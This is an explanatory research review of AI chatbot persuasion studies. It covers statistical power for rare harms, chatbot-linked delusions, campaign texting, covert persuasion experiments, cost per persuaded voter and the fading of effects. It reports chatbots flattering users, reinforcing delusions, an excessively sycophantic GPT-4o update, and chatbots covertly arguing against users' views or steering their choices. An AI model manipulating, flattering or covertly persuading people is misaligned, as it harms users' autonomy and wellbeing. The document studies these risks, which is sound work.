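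Payment and attention checks probably make participants more attentive than ordinary users. In their study of political actions, Hackenburg and colleagues list the "captive attention" of paid participants as a limitation. A worker who could lose the fee is likely to read a chatbot's replies more closely than someone who is also watching football. People who skip the factual claims that made models persuasive can't be persuaded by them.

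Experience with surveys probably makes paid participants harder to sway, because a debriefing from an earlier study may protect them the way Orchinik and Rand's warning did. Workers can download their Prolific records, as participants in Sehgal and colleagues' study did, so researchers could ask for these records and check whether people who have taken part in several AI studies are swayed less.

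The effect of screening is harder to predict. A writing test removes people who struggle with written English. They might be easier to mislead than those who pass, or they might understand less of a long argument and so be less persuaded by it.

For a single political argument, participants' extra attention is probably the larger source of error, because many people outside a study would hardly read the argument. The estimate is more likely to be too low for influence that works through loneliness or trust built up over months, because the panel has too few of the people who would be most exposed to it.

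## Can a small average hide severe harm to a few people?

A study could miss a severe harm that affects few of a chatbot's users, even if its panel matched those users perfectly. Suppose a chatbot moves 2% of its users by one SD and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02 SD, or half a point on a 100-point scale with an SD of 25. Most readers would conclude from this result that the chatbot is harmless.

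Most studies couldn't even detect it. Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant effect when there is a real one of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, they need about:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ (average effect in SD)²

(The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power.) Because the formula squares the effect, detecting a harm that is ten times rarer requires a hundred times as many participants.

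| Share of users moved by 1 SD | Average effect | People needed per group | Affected people in a group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 SD | 390 | 200 |
| 2% | 0.02 SD | 39,000 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 SD | 15.7 million | 1 |

Adjusting for participants' first ratings reduces the number of people a study needs. If first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the 2% case requires about 14,000 people per group instead of 39,000. In Google's study of Gemini 3 Pro, 421 people talked to the chatbot, so a 2% subgroup would be about eight people.

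With 1,000 people per group and no adjustment, a study has a 7% chance of a significant result in the 2% case, compared with 5% if the chatbot had no effect. A null result is therefore very weak evidence against rare harm. The average can also be near zero because a chatbot calms some people and frightens others.

### Spread and extremes

Researchers can also compare how widely the same ratings spread in each group. If the average shift of 9.4 points in the largest experiment by Hackenburg's team had come from a random fifth of participants moving by 47 points, the SD of the ratings would have risen from 25 to about 31, which is easy to detect with 1,000 people per group. But if that fifth had mostly started with very low ratings, the spread might not have risen at all. In the 2% case, the SD would rise only from 25 to 25.2, which is too little to detect.

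Another option is to count the people whose beliefs moved very far. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 people, average belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, but 16% of those who heard the case against moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for. These large changes accounted for at least 6.4 points of the 12.1-point average fall and at least 2.8 points of the 13.6-point average rise.

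So the two averages were similar but the extremes were quite different, and here the larger extreme was on the side of accurate beliefs. The team made this comparison after seeing the data. The study also had no group without a persuasive conversation, so we don't know how many people would have moved by 40 points anyway.

Counting works best when the harm is a distinct event, such as a hospital admission. If none of 1,000 participants has such an event, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is still about 3 in 1,000 (roughly 3 divided by the number of people). If the event also happens to people who don't use AI, researchers need a control group, and detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 people per group. If the harm is instead a one-SD shift in 1 in 1,000 people, detecting it through the average takes 15.7 million per group.

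### Looking for the people affected

The simplest way to look for uneven effects is to list some subgroups in advance, such as people who live alone, and estimate the effect in each. Listing them in advance keeps researchers from trying one split after another until something turns up. But a significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the effects differ. To show that, researchers need an interaction test, which estimates the difference between the two effects. With two groups of equal size, detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect, and a difference half as large takes 16 times as many.

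Testing many traits also produces false positives. With six independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 26%, and with 14 tests it is 51%. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) tested six demographic traits in a debate experiment, and only political affiliation seemed to matter. Republicans had 60% higher odds of moving toward their opponent's position (95% interval 6% to 141%, p = 0.02). This could easily be luck, and it would not pass the stricter threshold of 0.008, which is 0.05 divided by the six tests. However, stricter thresholds also make a real vulnerability harder to find.

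Researchers can use machine learning to search for differences in effect across many traits at once. One method, a causal forest, repeatedly splits participants by their traits into smaller groups that respond differently to the treatment. It does this many times and averages the results to predict the effect on each participant. This prediction is an average for people with similar recorded traits, though researchers often call it an individual effect. If nobody asked participants whether they had stopped seeing their friends, researchers can't use the forest to find out whether the effect differs for those who had.

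Costello and colleagues applied a causal forest to the 3,996 participants in their four experiments to estimate how much each person's final belief would differ depending on which side the AI argued. The difference was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. It was 5.4 points larger for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, and smaller among frequent AI users. More educated people were slightly harder to move, while political views, religiosity, race and age were not reliably linked to how far people moved.

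Sorting people by noisy estimates can exaggerate the gap between quarters, so these figures need to be replicated in a new sample. A quarter is also a large enough group that its average could still hide a few severe cases. If 2% of the participants were exceptionally susceptible, that would be about 80 people, or at most 8% of the 1,000 in the most susceptible quarter. The resistance of frequent users is mildly reassuring, but that group also includes people who use AI all day for spreadsheets.

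The fourth method is enriched sampling, or deliberately recruiting people thought to be at risk. If 20% of the participants are susceptible instead of 2%, the study needs 390 people per group instead of 39,000. Paid panels can supply some at-risk participants. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, using a standard questionnaire about early symptoms of psychosis. 28% scored above the cut-off for elevated risk, though the questionnaire can't diagnose anyone. Among participants who had used AI, 22% of the elevated-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. The survey can't show whether AI use worsens symptoms or people with symptoms turn to AI more.

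An experiment could separate these explanations, but an ethics board would have to approve it. Costello and colleagues had to tell misled participants about the deception and give them a second conversation that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this cut belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. A correction may be an adequate safeguard for someone who is unsure about Area 51, but nobody can promise that it would undo a delusion. Researchers could instead randomly give some at-risk users extra protection and test whether their symptoms improve. They could also test chatbots with simulated users. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses written profiles of people with increasing levels of delusion and distress, including one who calls the chatbot a lifeline. Such tests show how a chatbot replies to a person in trouble, but they can't measure how the replies affect a real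 person.

In longer studies, the people who are harmed may also drop out. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected personality profiles and four weekly AI conversations from Italian adults so that researchers could study who responds to persuasion. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 770 completed everything and passed the quality checks. If people who found the conversations upsetting dropped out, the data would make the conversations look safer than they were.

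### Political opinions move fairly evenly

For political opinions, there is good evidence that AI's persuasive effects are not confined to a small minority. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The study used 14 traits to divide the people being persuaded into 49 overlapping subgroups. AI was significantly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of these, and its lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. After correction for multiple tests, only people's initial attitude and how much they knew about the issue made a difference to the lead. It was 8.7 points among people who started fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who started fairly supportive, who had less room to move.

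These figures measure AI's lead over humans, so they might not fully reveal a group that was twice as easy for both to persuade. Of participants who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, 16.5 percentage points more than after talking to a human. This is more direct evidence, because an effect on only 2% of people could not produce a gap that large.

Research on political advertising suggests the same. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck report 59 experiments run during the 2016 US presidential campaign, with 34,000 people in total. The advertisements moved opinions of candidates by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Responses did not differ significantly between Democrats, Republicans and independents, or between people in closely contested states and people elsewhere. The 59 results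 varied little more than chance would predict, but four of the estimates for candidates' favourability were statistically significant. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only those four, readers might have invented theories about why advertising sometimes works and sometimes backfires.

In other tasks, a person's way of thinking seems to matter. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions. Participants who enjoy thinking hard (those with a high "need for cognition") were best at resisting persuasion. Flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion. The first of the four experiments had only 123 participants, all students, so the size of such differences is uncertain.

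The political evidence rules out large differences in how people react, across the traits that researchers usually record. It doesn't rule out a very strong reaction in one person in a thousand, because the comparison with human persuaders had 6,923 participants, who would include only about seven such people.

### Harms reported by a few

Reports of delusions, self-harm and emotional dependence suggest that AI may severely harm a few people even when its average effect is small. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. In 38 of them, about 1 in 1,400, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse, most often by strengthening delusions. The search could find only cases that staff had recorded, so the true number is probably higher.

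Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* estimates how common AI psychosis is in a wider population by asking the blog's readers about people they know. Readers reported 77 cases among roughly 620,000 relatives, colleagues and closest friends, or about one per 8,000. Sixty of the cases were described clearly and fitted a loose definition of psychosis. Of these 60 people, 19 already had a psychotic illness, another 19 had other risk factors, such as drug use, and 16 had picked up odd ideas without becoming clearly psychotic. Only six had become fully psychotic with no earlier warning sign that the reader knew of. The method is crude, since readers were in effect diagnosing people they knew, but it gave about the right answer when the blog used it to estimate how many people have an identical twin.

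The most detailed collection of cases comes from a support group's online forms. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports, about half by the people affected and half by relatives or friends. Clinicians judged that 55% of the reports described delusions. Four reports described a suicide, and 13 concerned people under 18, whom the persuasion experiments exclude. Where the reports gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. An earlier psychiatric diagnosis appears in 32% of the reports, which is probably too low because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses. The share was 55% among people describing their own case and 9% in reports by others. Since only people who believed a chatbot had done harm filled in the forms, the reports can't show how common such harm is.

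The average harm may be small because the harm is concentrated in a few people. A political argument gives people information, and most people respond to information in similar ways. A delusion may instead grow with each conversation. The user suggests an odd idea, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes excited, sleeps badly, sees less of their friends and returns with a stronger version of the idea. Suppose each exchange multiplies the strength of the idea by 0.9 for one person and by 1.1 for another. After one exchange, the two people hardly differ. After 30, the idea has 4% of its original strength in the first person and 17 times its original strength in the second. If delusions grow this way, a single-session study would miss nearly all of the harm, and a chatbot that learned in training to single out susceptible users could concentrate the harm further.

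The other explanation is that chatbots affect many people slightly, and only those who were already close to illness end up in the reports. Suppose symptoms follow a bell curve, and people more than 3 SD above the mean, or 135 in 100,000, are severely ill. If a chatbot raised everyone's symptoms by 0.1 SD, the number would rise to 187, an increase of more than a third. Nearly all the new cases would be people who already had many symptoms, even though the chatbot had affected everybody equally.

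The kind of study needed to detect the harm depends on which explanation is right. An average effect of 0.1 SD takes about 1,600 people per group to detect, so an experiment of ordinary size could find it if researchers measured symptoms instead of political opinions. If the harm is concentrated in a few people, researchers will need at-risk participants and months of observation. The people in the blog's survey who only picked up odd ideas could be a sign of a broader, milder effect, but mild cases seldom reach a hospital or a support group, so the existing reports can't show which explanation is right.

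### One user in a thousand

A harm that affects one user in a thousand would be nearly invisible in a short study, but it could affect about 900,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, based on the total of about 900 million that Morrin and colleagues cite. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, which Platformer calculated was 1.2 million people at the time.

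Such a rate doesn't show how many people the AI has harmed. For that, we would need to know:

harm caused by the AI = rate among its users − rate the same users would have had without it

Even if chatbots had no effect, many of their users would develop psychosis. Roughly 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, which amounts to about 240,000 new cases a year among 900 million users. All of those people would have been talking to a chatbot around the time they fell ill. Comparing users with non-users doesn't isolate the effect of chatbots either, because people at risk of psychosis seem to use AI more intensively. Chatbots may also help some of them. The Danish records include patients who used chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

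*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the current evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Even in a single well-documented case, it can be hard to isolate the cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, and not the primary cause.

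Changes to a chatbot offer a better clue. Only 86 of the 185 reports to the support group gave a date, and in most of those the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, ChatGPT gained memory across conversations, and OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. But the number of users was growing too. Random assignment would be more convincing. If a chatbot raised the yearly rate of new psychotic disorders by a tenth, from about 27 to 29 in 100,000, a one-year experiment would need roughly 6 million people per group to detect it. A large developer could reach that number by releasing an update to a random half of its users first, but it would also need access to their health records.

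## What happens when people are free not to listen?

Most persuasion experiments rely on forced exposure, meaning that researchers assign people to a conversation and don't pay those who leave early. Most participants in the largest experiment by Hackenburg's team chatted for longer than their fee required, so money doesn't fully explain why they stayed, but it did get them to start. Outside a study, a campaign or a scammer has to find people who will talk without being paid and then keep them talking.

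Take-up is the share of people offered a conversation who actually have it. If the offer has no effect on those who decline, then:

effect on everyone offered = take-up × effect on those who take part

In the 2026 US midterm elections, a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). The software can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign replied. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their study of political actions that experiments have found effects on attitudes of 10 percentage points or more. If the voters who replied moved by 10 points, the average effect across everyone the campaign texted would be 0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points. The campaign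 would gain 170 supporters for every 100,000 voters it texted, compared with 10,000 if everyone had taken part.

Even 170 may be an overestimate, because a reply can be a request to stop texting, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. An hour is a strict standard, since the conversations in Hackenburg's experiment lasted nine minutes, but if only the voters who stayed that long were persuaded, the effect would be between 0.017 and 0.034 points.

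The texts may also have affected the voters who ignored them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people to imagine being contacted about a political issue by a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and reported a penalty both for trying to persuade and for using AI. If the texts made the other 98.3% of voters 0.18 points less favourable on average, the campaign would lose more support than it gained.

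The people who reply may also respond differently from paid participants. Tadepalli suspects that anyone willing to join a persuasion study doesn't hold their beliefs very strongly, in which case the 10-point figure would be too high for ordinary voters. But people who answer a campaign's texts have also chosen to take part, without being paid, so they may be just as open to argument. Or they may already support the candidate, in which case the texts could change little.

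Low take-up protects the electorate better than it protects the people who reply. A fraudster can profit even if only one person in a thousand replies, because messages cost very little to send. The effect on everyone offered the chance to take part is the right measure of the risk to an election, but for fraud, the effect on those who do take part matters at least as much.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

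Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users decide what to talk about. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- The covert group had a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. It did so by stealth.
- The control group had the same kind of chatbot without this modification.
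- The open group also had the unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, or 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 percentage points. Both results come from the same experiment, so a different sample or policy can't explain the more than tenfold gap.

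The smaller estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.09 SD either way, assuming three groups of equal size and no adjustment for earlier answers. The true effect of the covert chatbot could then be zero, or as large as 0.12 SD, which is still only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

The gap may exist because people heard the covert arguments and resisted them, or because they hardly heard them. The chatbot made these arguments only when the policy came up, and someone who uses an assistant for recipes and work emails could easily go eight weeks without mentioning it.

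If the covert chatbot affected only people who discussed the policy with it, the take-up formula gives the effect on them as 0.034 SD divided by their share of the group. If everybody discussed the policy, they moved by only 0.034 SD. If a quarter did, those people moved by 0.14 SD. If only a tenth did, they moved by 0.34 SD, nearly as much as people in the open group, and there would be no resistance to explain.

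The covert arguments are unlikely to have failed because they were covert, since neither of two experiments on disclosure suggests that hiding a chatbot's aim makes it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the conversation that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive aim and showed its instructions word for word. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the study's 60 policy issues. The analysis pulled each issue's estimate toward the overall average, so the agreement between issues is less striking than it sounds. Costello and colleagues found that announcing the AI's aim made no clear difference in their conspiracy experiment.

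However, a chatbot that has to hide its aim can't argue as hard. In Hackenburg's experiment, conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, but an assistant that answered a passing remark about taxes with 20 statistics would soon reveal its aim. The covert group may therefore have had little exposure to persuasion, with few conversations about the policy and few arguments in each.

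Fading probably explains only part of the gap. An argument from the second week had six weeks to wear off by the end of the experiment, while the open conversation came after the period of ordinary use. If the covert effect had shrunk to 40% of its original size, about what remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, it would have started at 0.085 SD, which is less than a quarter of 0.36. (Repeated arguments might also build on each other, which complicates the calculation.)

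Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. This holds for the conditions they tested, since the average user's views hardly changed, whether because people resisted the covert arguments or because they encountered too few of them. The reason matters under other conditions. If people resisted, covert argument should stay weak even when a policy is in the news every day. If they encountered too little of it, the effect should grow as an election approaches and people ask about politics more often, and a company could increase it further by having its chatbot bring up the subject. Researchers could test which explanation is right by asking a random half of users, whichever version of the chatbot they have, to discuss the policy with it once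 a week.

One percentage point would also be a lot if it held across a large population, and the owner of a popular assistant doesn't need to recruit anybody to reach one. It is about six times the 0.17 points from the campaign's text messages. This comparison assumes the best estimate is correct, though, and the true effect may be zero.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Political scientists have long divided persuasion into two steps. A voter must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) take this distinction from a 1992 book by John Zaller and argue that AI studies have mostly measured acceptance and ignored the cost of getting people to receive the message.

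They first measured acceptance. In the first of two experiments, 5,198 Prolific participants either watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher argue for three minutes that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, or discussed the subject with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved support by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The second experiment used a newer model, three issues and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and again the chatbot had no advantage.

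Chen and colleagues compared the cost of reaching people through YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip with the cost of three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat, tried again with an offer of $1 per conversation, and calculated the price of a conversation on Prolific.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
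|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, users from Meta paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The last column is the cost divided by the effect as a proportion. For the YouTube advertisement, that is $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that a video would keep only 1% of its experimental effect outside the study, while a chatbot would keep all of it. The 1% was the lowest answer in a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the video would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. Applying 14% to the chatbot too would raise its price to roughly $340 to $530, but 14% is probably too low for a chatbot,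 because someone who writes back is more attentive than someone waiting for an advertisement to end.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. They also found that the people they recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than those on Prolific, so the effect on them may have been smaller than 5 points. If the effect was 2.5 points, the two Meta prices would double to $148 and $106, and the chatbot would lose its advantage over video even under the 1% assumption.

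The other problem is scale, because Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the US. A campaign that persuaded 5% of them would gain 5,500 votes. Showing the $1 offer to 130 million American adults would produce an estimated 57,000 votes, compared with 21,000 from a month of YouTube advertising to 42 million viewers. The chatbot has a 5-point effect on people who talk to it, but so few do that the offer's effect per person reached is 0.04 points, close to the video's 0.05.

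Newer models have changed how likely people are to accept a message once they engage with it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. A chatbot with twice the effect would halve the cost per persuaded voter only if people replied at the same rate.

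### The 73 people who wrote back

The offer of $1 became the best-known evidence that people don't want to discuss politics with AI. Researchers at Yale showed it to 8,000 people on Facebook, and only 73 had a conversation of at least two rounds, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of Science's August 2026 feature *AI chatbots are becoming experts at changing people's minds. What's their secret?* The figures match the Meta trial by Chen and colleagues, which ran for two days in March 2025 and in which people dropped out at every stage.

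| Stage | People | Share of those who saw the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the advertisement | 8,253 | 100% |
| Took the survey | 248 | 3.0% |
| Left an email address to receive $1 | 168 | 2.0% |
| Wrote at least one message to the chatbot | 102 | 1.2% |
| Wrote at least two messages | 73 | 0.9% |

Most of the 8,180 people scrolled past an advertisement, as people do with advertisements for almost anything, and many may not have read it, so their silence doesn't show that they refused to talk politics with an AI. The 248 who took the survey are more informative. They chose to open it, with a dollar on offer, and 59% of them still said nothing to the chatbot. At least 66 people left an address for the payment without writing anything to it.

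The earlier advertisement without payment shows the same pattern. It reached 14,523 accounts and got 650 clicks, but only 55 people wrote anything, so more than nine in ten clicks led to no conversation. The opening line may have put some people off. In the example Chen and colleagues give, the chatbot immediately asks for the user's thoughts on tuition fees for undocumented immigrants, which is a demanding question for someone casually browsing social media. A more skilful opening might have kept more of them. On the other hand, a university placed the advertisements, and Chen and colleagues suspect that a campaign would get an even weaker response.

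### Can election results show whether AI persuades?

Several researchers think AI persuasion will have limited effect because few people will choose to engage with it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments but argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), Rand, who has co-written several of the persuasion studies, also thinks it is hard to get people to engage, though he expects chatbots to become more important in campaigns.

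Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasion in studies doesn't translate to the real world. His main evidence is the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. If these ads had changed minds late in the campaign, he reasons, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

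This is good evidence against very large effects. If AI messages had moved the whole electorate 10 points toward Republicans in the final weeks, something else would have had to push it 14 points the other way. But a 10-point effect multiplied by a 1.7% reply rate gives an expected effect of only 0.17 points. A four-point polling error is more than 20 times as large and could hide it. Polls can miss because certain voters don't answer them or because turnout is unusual. Republicans might have done slightly worse without the advertisements, but we can't tell from the election result because there was no second election without the advertisements to compare it with.

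An effect this small would be hard to detect even in a randomised experiment. If votes were split evenly between two candidates, the experiment would need about 1.4 million voters per group to detect a difference of 0.17 points, according to the power formula from the previous section.

The $187 million also paid for advertisements rather than the kind of conversations the chatbot studies test. Viewers can't argue with an advertisement, even if AI generated it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that campaign advertisements move vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero. If AI makes advertisements cheaper to produce but no more convincing, we should expect about the same effect.

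Tadepalli's other evidence concerns foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This supports Simon's argument about attention, since we can't tell whether an operation's messages would have convinced an audience if it never had one. But the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and a covert campaign that people took for ordinary conversation would be harder to find.

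### When users start the conversation

In the campaign texts and the Meta trials, somebody else chose the subject and looked for people willing to discuss it. In most chatbot conversations, the user chooses the subject and starts the conversation. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* notes that people already ask chatbots for advice on matters "ranging from the trivial to the existential", and Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six popular chatbots in March 2025. Someone who asks whether to stop taking a medicine, or how to invest an inheritance, is already paying attention to the chatbot.

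People also seem to steer conversations toward their own decisions. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them up to five minutes with an AI assistant to discuss inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. Participants could choose what to ask, and they mostly asked about their household budgets. The AI generally recommended cutting back, and this advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and assigned them to the conversation, so this is also forced exposure and can't show how many people would ask such questions at home.

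For advice, take-up is the share of users who ask about a subject. Suppose 30% of an assistant's users ask about diets over a year, and the assistant moves those users by 2 points toward a particular product. The average effect across all users is 0.6 points, more than three times the estimate for the campaign texts, even though the conversation is a fifth as persuasive. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a low reply rate for political messages may not carry over to health or money. Huxiu mentions an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books and 68% of people chose it, compared with the 50% expected from an even split, which suggests that a covert preference can work when people have come to make that very choice.

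The eight-week experiment is still a reason for caution, because its participants also chose what to talk about and the covert chatbot barely changed their views. But it tested only one economic policy, and few people need a chatbot's help with economic policy the way they do with a rash or a debt. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a harmless choice that comes up often, such as which of two equally good exercise plans to follow. They would need to report how many people asked about exercise, and how often, alongside the average effect.

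## Do the effects fade or build up?

Retention is the share of a conversation's immediate effect that remains later. It determines how much lasting change a single conversation causes and how much of that change is left for the next conversation to add to.

### Ten months after an argument

Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI and human persuaders has the longest follow-up so far. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated one of ten UK policy positions and then exchanged messages with an AI or a person who argued for it, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

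| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

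The debaters prepared for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Those who came back for coaching spent another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers shortened and slowed its replies. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When its replies were limited to about 55 words and delayed by 92 seconds, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Most of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it supplies.

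The team had reason to expect the effect to fade quickly, because people who receive a rapid stream of claims have little time to argue back. Opinions that change without much thought tend to be less stable.

In September 2026 the team invited all 4,055 participants in the three studies back, and 2,782 (69%) rated the same positions again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). Among the conversations that participants re-rated, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). That left 14% of the AI's original effect and 5% of the humans'. The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (0.5 to 2.4).

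The prediction that the AI's effects would fade faster than the humans' did not come true, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that they fade more slowly. Dividing the intervals by the immediate effects gives a retention of roughly 3% to 26% for the AI and −15% to 26% for the humans. The team did not preregister (publish in advance) a plan for the follow-up, though it used the same statistical models as in the main studies.

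The 31% who didn't return add some uncertainty. If all of them had gone back to their original opinions, the average effect across everyone would be 1.3 points, or 10% of the immediate effect. If they had all kept the full 12.9 points, the average would be 5.4 points, or about 41%. Neither assumption is realistic, but even under the second, more than half of the effect had faded.

Some of the drop may reflect politeness rather than forgetting. A participant who raised their rating to be polite has little reason to do so again ten months later, when no chatbot has just been arguing with them. If 4 of the 12.9 points were politeness, the real effect would have fallen from 8.9 points to 1.9, and retention would be 21%. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. That is a good argument that the remaining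 1.9 points were real, but the 11 points that disappeared could still have included some politeness.

### Follow-ups that found less fading

Other studies have found much more persistence. The best known, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), is the predecessor of the conspiracy experiments in earlier sections. In its first study, a conversation of about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a participant's chosen conspiracy theory by 16.8 points more than one on a neutral topic. Two months later, belief had changed by an estimated 0.03 points since the end of the conversation (−2.24 to 2.31). Even a change at the edge of that interval would have undone only about a seventh of the effect. When the researchers assumed that the 14% who did not complete the follow-up had fully returned to their original belief, an effect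 of 12.7 points remained.

Those figures come from the original article, which has since needed a correction. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 748 participants in the first study and 1,346 in the second. The revised summary still reports a drop of about 20% that lasted two months. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two separate experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The exact numbers may shift a little, but the finding looks sound. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* also reports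 a durable reduction in belief in antisemitic theories.

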